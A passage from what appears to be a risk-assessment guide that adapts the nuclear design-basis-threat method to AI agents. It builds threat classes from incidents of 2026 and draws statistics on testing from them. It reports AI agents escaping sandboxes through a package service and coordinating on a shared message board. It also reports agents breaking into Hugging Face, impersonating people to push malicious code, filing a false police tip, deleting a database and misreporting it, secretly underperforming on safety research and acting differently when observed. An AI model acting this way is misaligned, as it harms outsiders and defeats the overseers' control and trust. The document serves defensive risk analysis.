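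Nuclear regulators already vary protection with the possible consequences. The Commission's proposal would let some owners of spent fuel in dry casks stop protecting it against the design basis threat if the casks stand apart from any operating reactor. The casks are robust, and there is no working reactor there to sabotage. The proposal would also tighten the rules against theft of a more highly enriched fuel that terrorists might use in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed that change, though it opposed most of the package.

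The exemption for plants with no achievable target set suggests that an agent can skip the full analysis if it could cause none of the serious losses on the list even without active measures. An agent that writes advertising slogans on a machine with no network connection and no private data would qualify. An agent that is harmless only because an engineer reads its log would still need the full analysis, since reading the log is an active measure.

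### How a badly worded loss shows itself later

Flaws in a definition often appear months after the board approves it, in a test or after an incident. Changing the wording is then awkward because somebody's system has just failed under it.

Suppose the payroll company writes that an agent must not cause "serious damage to payroll data". In a test, an agent deletes three tables and engineers restore them in two hours. The security team records a failure and the engineering team records a pass, and both results fit the definition. The teams would have agreed on the result if the company had written "loss of payroll data that we cannot restore before the next pay run".

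Defining the loss as "any unauthorised action" causes trouble sooner, at the screening stage. No behaviour can be ruled out, because even an agent that opens the wrong folder by mistake has done something unauthorised. The company then has to design against everything, and the engineer who reads the log has to find the serious alert among hundreds of trivial ones.

Losses from unnoticed errors are the hardest to word. A company cannot count errors it hasn't noticed, so testers have no way to measure "no undetected errors in the code". They can instead test "no employee receives the wrong pay for more than one pay run" by planting a known error in a copy of the system, running the usual checks and seeing whether anyone catches it before the second pay run.

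A numerical threshold helps only if people can agree on how to measure the loss. If the company defines a loss as "harm above one million dollars", someone will have to estimate the harm after an incident, and that person will probably want the estimate to fall below the threshold. A count of the people whose bank details leaked is much harder to dispute.

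## Step two: gather evidence of what agents do

The payroll company now has a graded list of losses. In the threat assessment, it works out which of them an agent could cause and how. A threat assessment for agents draws on incidents, tests, trends in what models can do, and judgement about abilities that no agent has yet shown.

Intelligence analysts often give a report two grades, one for the reliability of its source and one for the credibility of its content. An agent operator can combine these into one grade for credibility (did this happen as described?) and add another for relevance (could it happen here?). The company's own log of the deleted tax tables would score high on both. A laboratory's account of an extreme test may be just as credible but much less relevant to a payroll business, and a reader couldn't tell that from a single grade of "medium".

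### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and many of them shared one set of credentials for it.

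Two models took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. From July 8, they used flaws in the package service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than thirteen hours.

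Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On July 19, eleven days after the agents first accessed the internet, OpenAI began investigating an alert that agents were attacking its own infrastructure. A day later, it connected those attacks to the break-in. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

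There had been signs for two months:

- **May 8:** An agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file behind.
- **May 12 and 13:** Another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.
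- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **July 4 and 5:** Heavy agent traffic knocked out the service. Investigators discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found.
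- **July 7:** Cyber tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI's staff saw several of these events as they happened, but in early July the people in charge of incident response had not yet grasped the importance of the message board. None of the May events did much damage, so an incident log of losses alone would probably have left them out. Yet by the end of May, agents had already shown that they would treat the package service as a way out and help each other use it. An operator should therefore log failed attempts and near misses as carefully as losses.

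OpenAI also looked into what had triggered the agents' behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to work.

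Few payroll companies will give their agent a hacking test, but many engineers give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a password has expired. The agent in the original May incident had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet.

### The British test

Later in July, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without breaking out of containment. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents open internet access and running them without the developers' misuse filters. The agents took 19 such actions in ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28.

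In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

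On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had gone undetected for three days because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

AISI warns against reading too much into the result. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI cannot be sure when they understood that they were contacting real people. But these caveats explain only part of what happened, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

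### Wrong about the internet, and wrong about a form

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Another model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points.

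Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) later reported a milder set of cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server with a basic flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

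In one incident on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields empty. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

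The false tip did far less damage than the software package, but it may be more useful evidence for the payroll company. The agent didn't need hacking skills or have to get past any barrier. It had a web page, a vague task and permission to press the button, which puts it in a similar position to an agent that answers customers' emails.

### Ordinary accidents

Coding agents have destroyed data in everyday use as well. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

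That same month, a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. By the user's account, the agent failed to create the folder, did not detect the failure, and overwrote one file after another as it tried to move them. Both agents misidentified what they were writing to, and neither had to work around a restriction because both already had write permission.

Google DeepMind found that most flagged incidents came from misunderstanding or excess zeal. If the payroll company sees the same pattern, most of its entries will look like Monday's deleted folder rather than Thursday's eleven-hour search. Counting incidents helps the company decide where engineers should spend their week, but it is less useful for estimating the worst case, because one incident like Thursday's can do more harm than a hundred like Monday's.

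Agents can also cause a loss without escaping or deleting anything. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

### Grading the accounts

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion deserves a high grade for credibility, even though OpenAI was writing about itself, because the two companies investigated separately and their findings matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service.

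Statements about why an agent did something deserve a lower grade than statements about what it did. In July, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind. After re-running the models with altered evidence and examining their internal activity, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The record of which systems the models entered did not depend on any explanation of why they entered them.

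Incident databases are useful for finding cases, but an operator should check the original source before relying on an entry. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated September 1 with an AI-written summary, covers events between April and July and reports three affected organisations. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

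For the payroll company, the grades might look like this:

| Evidence | Credibility | Relevance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own logs | High | High | Same agents and same access, though only for what the logs cover |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | High for events, medium for causes | Medium | A second company's findings match, but the test ran without the usual filters |
| AISI on its 122 runs | High | Medium | The institute had full records and disclosed its own mistakes, but it had given the agents open internet access |
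| Anthropic on real websites | Medium | High | Outsiders have few details to check, but the tasks were fairly ordinary |
| Lemkin on the deleted database | Medium | High | One customer's account, which the supplier acknowledged |
| OECD database entry | Low | Medium | Second-hand and soon out of date |

An account's relevance depends on the reader. A laboratory that runs hacking tests would give the first two outside accounts a high grade and might not care much about the deleted database.

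### Abilities that no agent has shown

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Anyone assessing threats in April 2026 from incidents alone would have assumed that agents act one at a time, and their assessment would have been out of date within weeks. Incident records cover only existing models, and the operator will soon be running newer ones.

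Analysts have to fill the gap in the evidence with judgement, which is easier to defend when they break the ability into parts. Suppose the payroll company wonders whether its coding agent and its email agent could work together against its wishes. Both can write to the ticket system. Agents at OpenAI left each other notes in a shared service, and one of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used. Each part of the ability has a precedent, so the company can reasonably assume that its two agents could work together, even though they have never exchanged messages.

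For abilities with no such precedent, the company has to rely on trends, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete. Someone should sign and date each judgement and note what would change it, because otherwise readers may later mistake a guess for a finding.

### What ten runs in 122 can support

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but this figure combines models with very different records, so it would mislead a board if presented as the rate at which agents misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, so the results break down as follows. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method assuming the runs were independent.

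| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 14% |

A company that uses Mythos 5 should use the figure in the first row, because the pooled figure is too low for that model by a factor of more than two. The five other models have clean records, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to rule out the same behavior in any of them.

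Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. Some later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on the internet. One inventive agent can make several later runs more likely to go wrong, so ten bad runs may amount to only a few separate events.

The figures also come from deliberately permissive conditions. To test how much this matters, OpenAI re-ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction in AISI's 8.2% would give about 1 run in 1,200. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI used a different test and nobody has shown that the reduction carries over. Still, it suggests that the rate in ordinary use could be far lower than 8.2% and still matter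 to a large operator.

The choice of denominator can make an even bigger difference. After its first search, Anthropic checked roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the same seven runs, a rate of one in 69 million. But those transcripts included training runs and sub-agent logs, and many of those agents presumably never had the opportunity to attack anyone. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. Six of the seven runs were among them, a rate of one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, though they describe almost the same events. An operator should count only the runs in which the agent could have caused the loss in question.

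### What a clean record can support

Most operators will see no serious event in their tests and will want to know what that proves. Let p be the true chance of an event in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

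Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the institute could have claimed only that the rate was below about 2.5%. An operator needs about 30,000 clean runs to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. If one event occurs in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs around 47,000 runs to make the same claim.

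At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator with 100,000 runs a day should expect ten events a day. To support a claim of less than one event a year, it would need about 110 million runs without an event, which is three years of its own traffic. At the same 1 in 10,000 rate, the payroll company, with perhaps fifty runs a day, would expect one event every two hundred days. It could accept that if each event were a deleted scratch folder, but not if the event involved forty thousand people's bank details.

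The rule also assumes that the testers notice every event. If they catch only a fraction d of events, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), so a team that catches half needs 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000. The team can roughly estimate d by planting known violations in a sample of logs and counting how many its reviewers find.

The calculation can be wrong if the test tasks differ from those in real use. Suppose the company tests its agent on 30,000 solvable tasks and sees nothing wrong. In real use, 2% of tasks are impossible as written, and the agent looks for a forbidden workaround in 1% of those. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit that the tests seemed to establish. A few hundred impossible tasks would probably have revealed this behaviour, while even 300,000 solvable ones would not have.

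Tests can therefore put a useful upper bound on how often minor losses happen when they are frequent, but most operators can't do enough runs to rule out a rare, catastrophic loss. For severe losses, it makes more sense to ask whether an agent has ever shown the ability to cause one. A single credible case is enough to establish that, regardless of the number of runs.

### What the records miss

Some acts are recorded but go undetected. Anthropic's first search for incidents used an AI agent to look through transcripts, and it missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that group in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and so discovered the January incident about seven months late. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's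 claim that the environment was simulated. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a search of transcripts from recent internal tests. In the tests that used the company's own sandbox software, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, although models had used several misconfigurations. This is decent evidence that break-outs were uncommon in those tests, but weaker evidence that there were none. A threat statement should not assume that break-outs are impossible because the search found none.

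Other acts never become public. The operator may keep quiet, or the victim may not know that an agent was involved. A police officer who reads an anonymous tip, for example, has no reason to suspect that software sent it. Published cases come mostly from organisations that search their own logs and are willing to disclose embarrassing findings, so a company with no published incidents may be careful or may not have looked. Even the published reports are incomplete. Anthropic withheld names and some details in October, partly because the affected organisations asked it to.

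An agent's behaviour can also change when it appears to notice that someone is watching. Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident afterwards and found it more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models would behave better on the real internet or merely recognise simulations more often.

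An operator can check for this by comparing tests with logs of everyday work. If the payroll company's agent never looks for a way round a block in two thousand tests but does so four times in two thousand ordinary jobs, the company should give the tests a lower grade for relevance and base its plans on the logs.

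## Step three: sort the behaviours and describe each by its attributes

The payroll company now has a list of losses and a graded collection of incidents and tests. To turn these into a threat statement, it groups agents' actions into behaviour classes, each with a common cause, and gives each class its own set of attributes. The IAEA's procedure also defines its types by their attributes, though authorities may label them "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience.

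Sorting by cause works well because the cause largely determines how an agent reacts to a barrier. An agent that has misread a request will usually stop when it lacks permission, but an agent intent on finishing its task may look for another way in.

### Five behaviour classes

Error covers harm that follows from a mistake. The agent misreads a request, picks the wrong folder or fails to notice that a command did not work. It does not try to get round restrictions, so it uses only the access the operator gave it. Speed and the number of copies matter most. An agent can overwrite a thousand files before an engineer opens the log, and fifty copies with the same misunderstanding can all make the same mistake in one morning. Skill matters less, since deleting a folder takes a single command.

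Overreach begins when an agent knowingly exceeds its permission in order to complete its assigned task. What the agent does after something blocks it distinguishes overreach from error. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents partly by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. But it is hard to establish what an agent knew. In the four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined, for example, the models had started with wrong information about their internet access. If the company can't tell error from overreach, it should assume overreach, which has the more demanding attributes: the model's full skill, and persistence until the task is finished or time runs out.

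Manipulation means that an agent acts on an outsider's instructions, typically found in an email, a web page or a document. The IAEA's list of attributes includes an adversary's ability to exploit insiders through collusion, coercion or deception, and deception is the closest match. Investigators can often separate manipulation from overreach by removing the planted text and running the same task again. A description of manipulation combines the agent's access and speed with the outsider's goal, some knowledge of the company and the patience to try again.

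Deliberate evasion covers an agent that works against its containment for ends that neither the operator nor an outsider gave it, such as avoiding a shutdown. An "end" here is an outcome that the agent's actions keep working towards, whether or not the agent experiences anything. If the company cancels the task, an overreaching agent has no reason to go on, but an evading agent still does. Concealment, patience and knowledge of the defences matter most, because such an agent might behave perfectly for weeks and then act when nobody is watching. There is much less public evidence of this class than of overreach. The nearest case may be the OpenAI model that secretly did worse work on safety research.

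An agent can belong in the evasion class without having a constant hidden aim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "pervasive" misalignment separately from the "context-dependent" kind, which appears only in some circumstances. Researchers disagree about which is more dangerous. In the forum discussion *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), RohanS leaned towards the view that rare lapses could carry serious risk by themselves, while Owen Cotton-Barratt thought most of the risk came from systems with consistently bad goals. A company choosing its barriers can include both kinds, since one lapse is enough to lose the bank details.

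Cooperation covers two or more agents, or an agent and a person, helping each other. It can accompany any of the other behaviours, but it needs its own class because it lets participants combine their access. The payroll company's coding agent might be able to read salaries but not send email, while its email agent can send email but not read salaries. Neither could leak the salaries alone, so an engineer who analyses one agent at a time would miss the danger. Restrictions on communication may not prevent cooperation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate despite such restrictions.

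People can help an agent knowingly or unknowingly. The IAEA tells authorities to consider an insider who disables something so that an outsider can act. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions. Those users would believe the request was routine.

The main attributes of the five classes compare roughly as follows:

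| Attribute | Error | Overreach | Manipulation | Evasion | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the operator granted | Granted access and anything left open | Granted access and whatever the outsider holds | Granted access and anything left open | Everyone's access combined |
| Skill | Matters little | The model's full skill | The agent's and the outsider's | Full skill, including any that tests missed | The best of any participant |
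| Speed | Seconds | Minutes to many hours | Seconds after reading the text | Fast or deliberately slow | Depends on how quickly messages pass |
| Persistence | Stops at a block | Until the task or the time ends | As long as the outsider keeps trying | Possibly across many tasks | One can continue where another stopped |
| Concealment | None | Usually little | In the planted text | Deliberate | Messages may resemble ordinary work |
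| Copies | All may repeat the mistake | Each may try a different way | One text may reach them all | May act alike without communicating | The main source of strength |
| Knowledge of the defences | None needed | Learned by trying | Whatever the outsider has found out | The whole statement and annex | Pooled |

These entries are only a starting point. "Many hours" is as vague as the IAEA's "high" funding, so the company has to replace it with a figure before anyone can design to it.

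### How other classifications compare

Apollo Research sorts outcomes rather than behaviours. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, and compared them by severity and persistence. Persistence here means the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has started, not how long an adversary keeps trying. The comparison produced three degrees:

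- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

With this scale, governments can avoid treating every malfunction as a catastrophe. It would be of little use to the payroll company, because even exposing forty thousand people's bank details would probably count as a deviation. The scale also can't replace the behaviour classes, since an error and an act of evasion could cause the same degree of harm. Apollo Research allows for both by distinguishing malfunctions that are misalignment from "pure malfunctions".

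Singh and colleagues come closer to describing an adversary. They write each threat to a test environment as six fields:

τ = (α, π, B, X, Y, V)

Here α is the actor's goal, knowledge and capability; π is the path it takes; B is the boundary it violates; X is the component it targets; Y is the consequence; and V records the control that should stop it, the evidence for that control and the remaining risk. The paper then describes ten classes of threat, including a misaligned or malicious system under test, an insider who manipulates records and a compromised plug-in.

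Only α belongs in a design basis threat, because the path, boundary and target describe one particular attack, and the company has already listed the consequences it wants to prevent. Singh and colleagues also put misaligned and malicious systems in one class, which covers both an agent that games its score and one that hides unsafe behaviour. It is better to separate these two when choosing barriers, because an agent that hides what it does requires different monitoring. Their most useful addition is a category of harm that operators might overlook, in which an attack on the evidence makes the containment system look stronger than it is. An agent that can edit its own test results could do this, so the access row should include that ability.

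The IAEA classifies insiders more simply, as passive or active and as violent or non-violent. The first distinction, between passing on information and taking part, applies easily to software. An agent that leaves a password in a ticket is passive, while the agent that uses it to open the database is active. Violence transfers less well, but an operator could ask instead whether the agent will destroy something in its way, such as a log or a running service. If it will, the company depends more on its backups.

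### Decide which behaviours to keep

The company next checks which classes could cause each loss. This corresponds to the IAEA's screening task, which considers capability first and motive second.

When a nuclear authority judges capability, it must ignore the defences already in place. The IAEA calls this deliberately conservative and explains that if an authority drops an adversary because a fence would stop it, the operator may later remove the fence, since nothing in the threat statement requires one. The same could happen at the payroll company. Suppose it leaves the email agent out of the statement because a network rule keeps that agent away from the payroll database. A year later, an engineer tidying the network deletes the rule because it addresses no threat in the statement.

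This is harder to apply to agents because the operator decides both what the agent can do and what holds it back. It is sensible to count the tools and credentials the agent has for its job as capability, and to ignore the gateway, the log reader and anything else that stops it from going further. The supplier's misuse filters are also defences, so tests without them give better evidence of capability. Good behaviour is partly a safeguard too, because developers train models to behave well, and the next version may not do so. The company should therefore leave good behaviour out of its judgement of capability and consider it only under motive.

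The IAEA advises caution about excluding a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. The authority should ask whether the perceived motive fits the consequence and whether it has enough confidence in the data. An agent that only wants to finish its task could have a reason to alter the live pay program, for example if a test keeps failing, but it would rarely have a reason to publish salaries. The company might therefore exclude deliberate publication by that agent and keep alteration of the pay program, provided that its evidence about the agent's aims comes from ordinary work and not only from tests that the agent may have recognised as tests.

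The authority must document why it excluded each adversary and reconsider the exclusion if relevant new information appears. An entry at the payroll company might read: "Overreach by the slogan-writing agent, excluded 12 March. In our tests the model could not write working code. Reopen if the supplier changes the model or anyone gives the agent a tool." A nuclear authority might leave an exclusion unchanged for years, but a model update could make the company's entry wrong overnight.

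### Build combinations that could exist

After screening, the company combines the remaining evidence into one description per class. The IAEA's warning against adding up the worst features of every adversary applies here too. A description of a thousand agents that each wait for months, know every alarm and have help from a bribed engineer doesn't fit a company with fifty runs a day and agents that keep no memory between jobs.

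Still, a combination of skills that would be unlikely in people can be credible in software. Rare skills are usually spread across different people, so twelve riflemen who are all expert burglars would be a surprise. Copies of an agent share all of the model's skills. If one copy can find flaws in software and write a persuasive email, they all can, so the company should not leave out either skill just because the combination seems unlikely in a person.

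The surrounding system sets the realistic limits. Planning over several weeks requires a memory or somewhere to leave notes. Running many copies requires a person, or an agent with the right permission, to start them. Careful concealment requires some knowledge of what the monitors record. For each extreme entry, the engineers can ask what the agent would need and whether the company provides it. If an agent could obtain the missing piece by getting past a defence, the engineers should keep the entry, since they are supposed to ignore existing defences.

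### Whether motive should count

Some people would leave motive out of a threat statement and design for the worst the model could do. Their strongest reason is that nobody can measure motive well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to game the benchmarks companies report. Even close study of the same events can leave motive unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of the evaluation.

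Another reason is that an outsider can manipulate even an agent with excellent aims, so a good disposition does not limit what the agent's access might be used for. A well-trained model may refuse some planted instructions, which weakens this argument, but few operators could rely on it to refuse all of them.

The opposing view is that planning for the worst wastes effort and can make an agent useless. If a model can find new flaws in almost any software, a company that always assumes it will might have to keep it off every important machine. Evidence about dispositions, which a statement of capability alone would leave out, also helps engineers direct their work. OpenAI's agents discussed unsolved tasks on their message board far more than solved ones, which suggests that an operator could prevent some overreach with little effort by giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible.

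This dispute overlaps with a wider disagreement about the incidents of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that people in AI safety mostly saw a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to give models the right aims, and expected it to worsen as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, though they don't consider the control of more capable agents solved. They also describe today's rogue agents as incompetent at hiding their traces. This is useful evidence for the concealment row, but later models may learn to hide their traces better.

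A review of Anthropic's August report shows how much weight outside experts have been willing to give to dispositions. Anthropic had argued separately that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had not detected. If they did have such misalignment, it thought its defences were only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. So for this worst case, Anthropic was most confident about its models' dispositions and least confident about its defences.

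*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

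The review supports putting capability first, but it also shows that a reassuring conclusion based on capability has limits. Anthropic itself acknowledges that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed judgement about a different danger, the automation of AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

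Motive is a poor foundation for the worst cases because its estimated rate can be badly wrong. The payroll company has about 18,000 runs a year. If its agent attempts a serious break-in once in 100,000 runs, the company should expect an attempt every five or six years. If the true rate is once in 1,000 runs, it should expect eighteen a year. A hundredfold error is quite possible, since OpenAI's preliminary results differed by that much between test and product conditions. A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten is equally effective at either rate, even if the company never learns the true one.

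The company should therefore consider motive when choosing what engineers work on and how to treat lesser losses, but use capability to decide which agents to guard against for the worst losses. If an agent could cause a high-grade loss, the company should assume evasion, whatever the agent's record. For a low-grade loss, a long record of ordinary work without overreach is enough reason to plan only for error.

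METR separated these questions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's summary, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, groups the findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". An operator who does the same can revise a judgement about motive without changing the entries for skill.

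Apollo Research argues that capability-based methods are not yet mature enough for systematic governance, and recommends starting instead with the agent's working environment, tools and permissions. The operator knows these better than anything else on the list, and removing a tool takes effect immediately. But if an agent needs a tool for its job, engineers still have to decide what level of skill in misusing it they will guard against.

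### Breaking a barrier to finish the job

Some behaviour fits two classes. Suppose the payroll company asks its coding agent to fix a program, and the fix requires a table from the live database, which the agent is not allowed to open. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the access system, breaks in, copies the table and completes the job. It states in its final report where the table came from.

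The agent has the skill the company expected from evasion, but its motive is overreach. Real cases have looked similar. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to their test, and Anthropic attributed the incidents involving its models partly to their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The case belongs under overreach when sorted by cause. Overreach can be skilled, but the company might overlook this and describe an overreaching agent as one that tries a few obvious alternatives, listing skilled break-ins only under evasion. It might then exclude evasion because its agents have shown no aims of their own. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for stopping a skilled break-in by an agent that is only trying to finish its work.

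To close that gap, the company should assume that an overreaching agent has all the skill and persistence the model has shown in any setting. The classes then differ mainly in concealment, timing and what happens when the task ends, and these differences affect which controls will work. If an agent can hand back an impossible task, it may never attempt the break-in, and an overreaching agent will often leave an accurate log. Neither helps much against evasion, so the company needs records that the agent cannot alter and monitoring that continues between tasks.

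Deception alone doesn't determine which class applies. The second axis of METR's chart measures deceptiveness, and the coding agent would score low on it but high on overreach. The agent that invented several people during AISI's test was plainly deceptive, but it was still pursuing its assigned challenge. If investigators can't establish the cause of an incident, they can leave that field open and record the skill, access, persistence and concealment the agent showed, since engineers can design against those without knowing why it acted.

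## Step four: set the level and decide who answers for anything above it

The payroll company now has a description of each behaviour class, based on what agents have done so far. It still has to decide how much more capable than that an agent it should plan for, how far it may lower that level because of the cost of defences, and who will deal with an agent that exceeds it. The IAEA treats these as policy choices to be made after analysts have described the adversary, so two authorities with the same evidence can set different levels.

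The US Department of Energy writes the design basis threat for its own nuclear sites. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) compared that threat with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for sites where attackers might try to release radiation. Both agencies derived the number of attackers from intelligence about the size of terrorist cells, and their analyses of past vehicle bombs were similar. But the department included several weapons that the Commission left out, and power plants would have needed substantial extra defences against them. Intelligence alone can hardly explain the difference, because the Commission's analysts had considered some of the same weapons and removed them while drafting.

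### How industry comments reached the 2003 threat

The Commission's analysts had a reasonable method for judging evidence. For each weapon or tactic, they asked which groups had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and how stable the country was. A weapon seen only in civil wars would count for less than one that terrorists had used in North America.

In January 2003, the analysts sent a draft of the new threat to federal agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry. They continued to study intelligence while the comments came in. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several entries:

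| Entry | The industry's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
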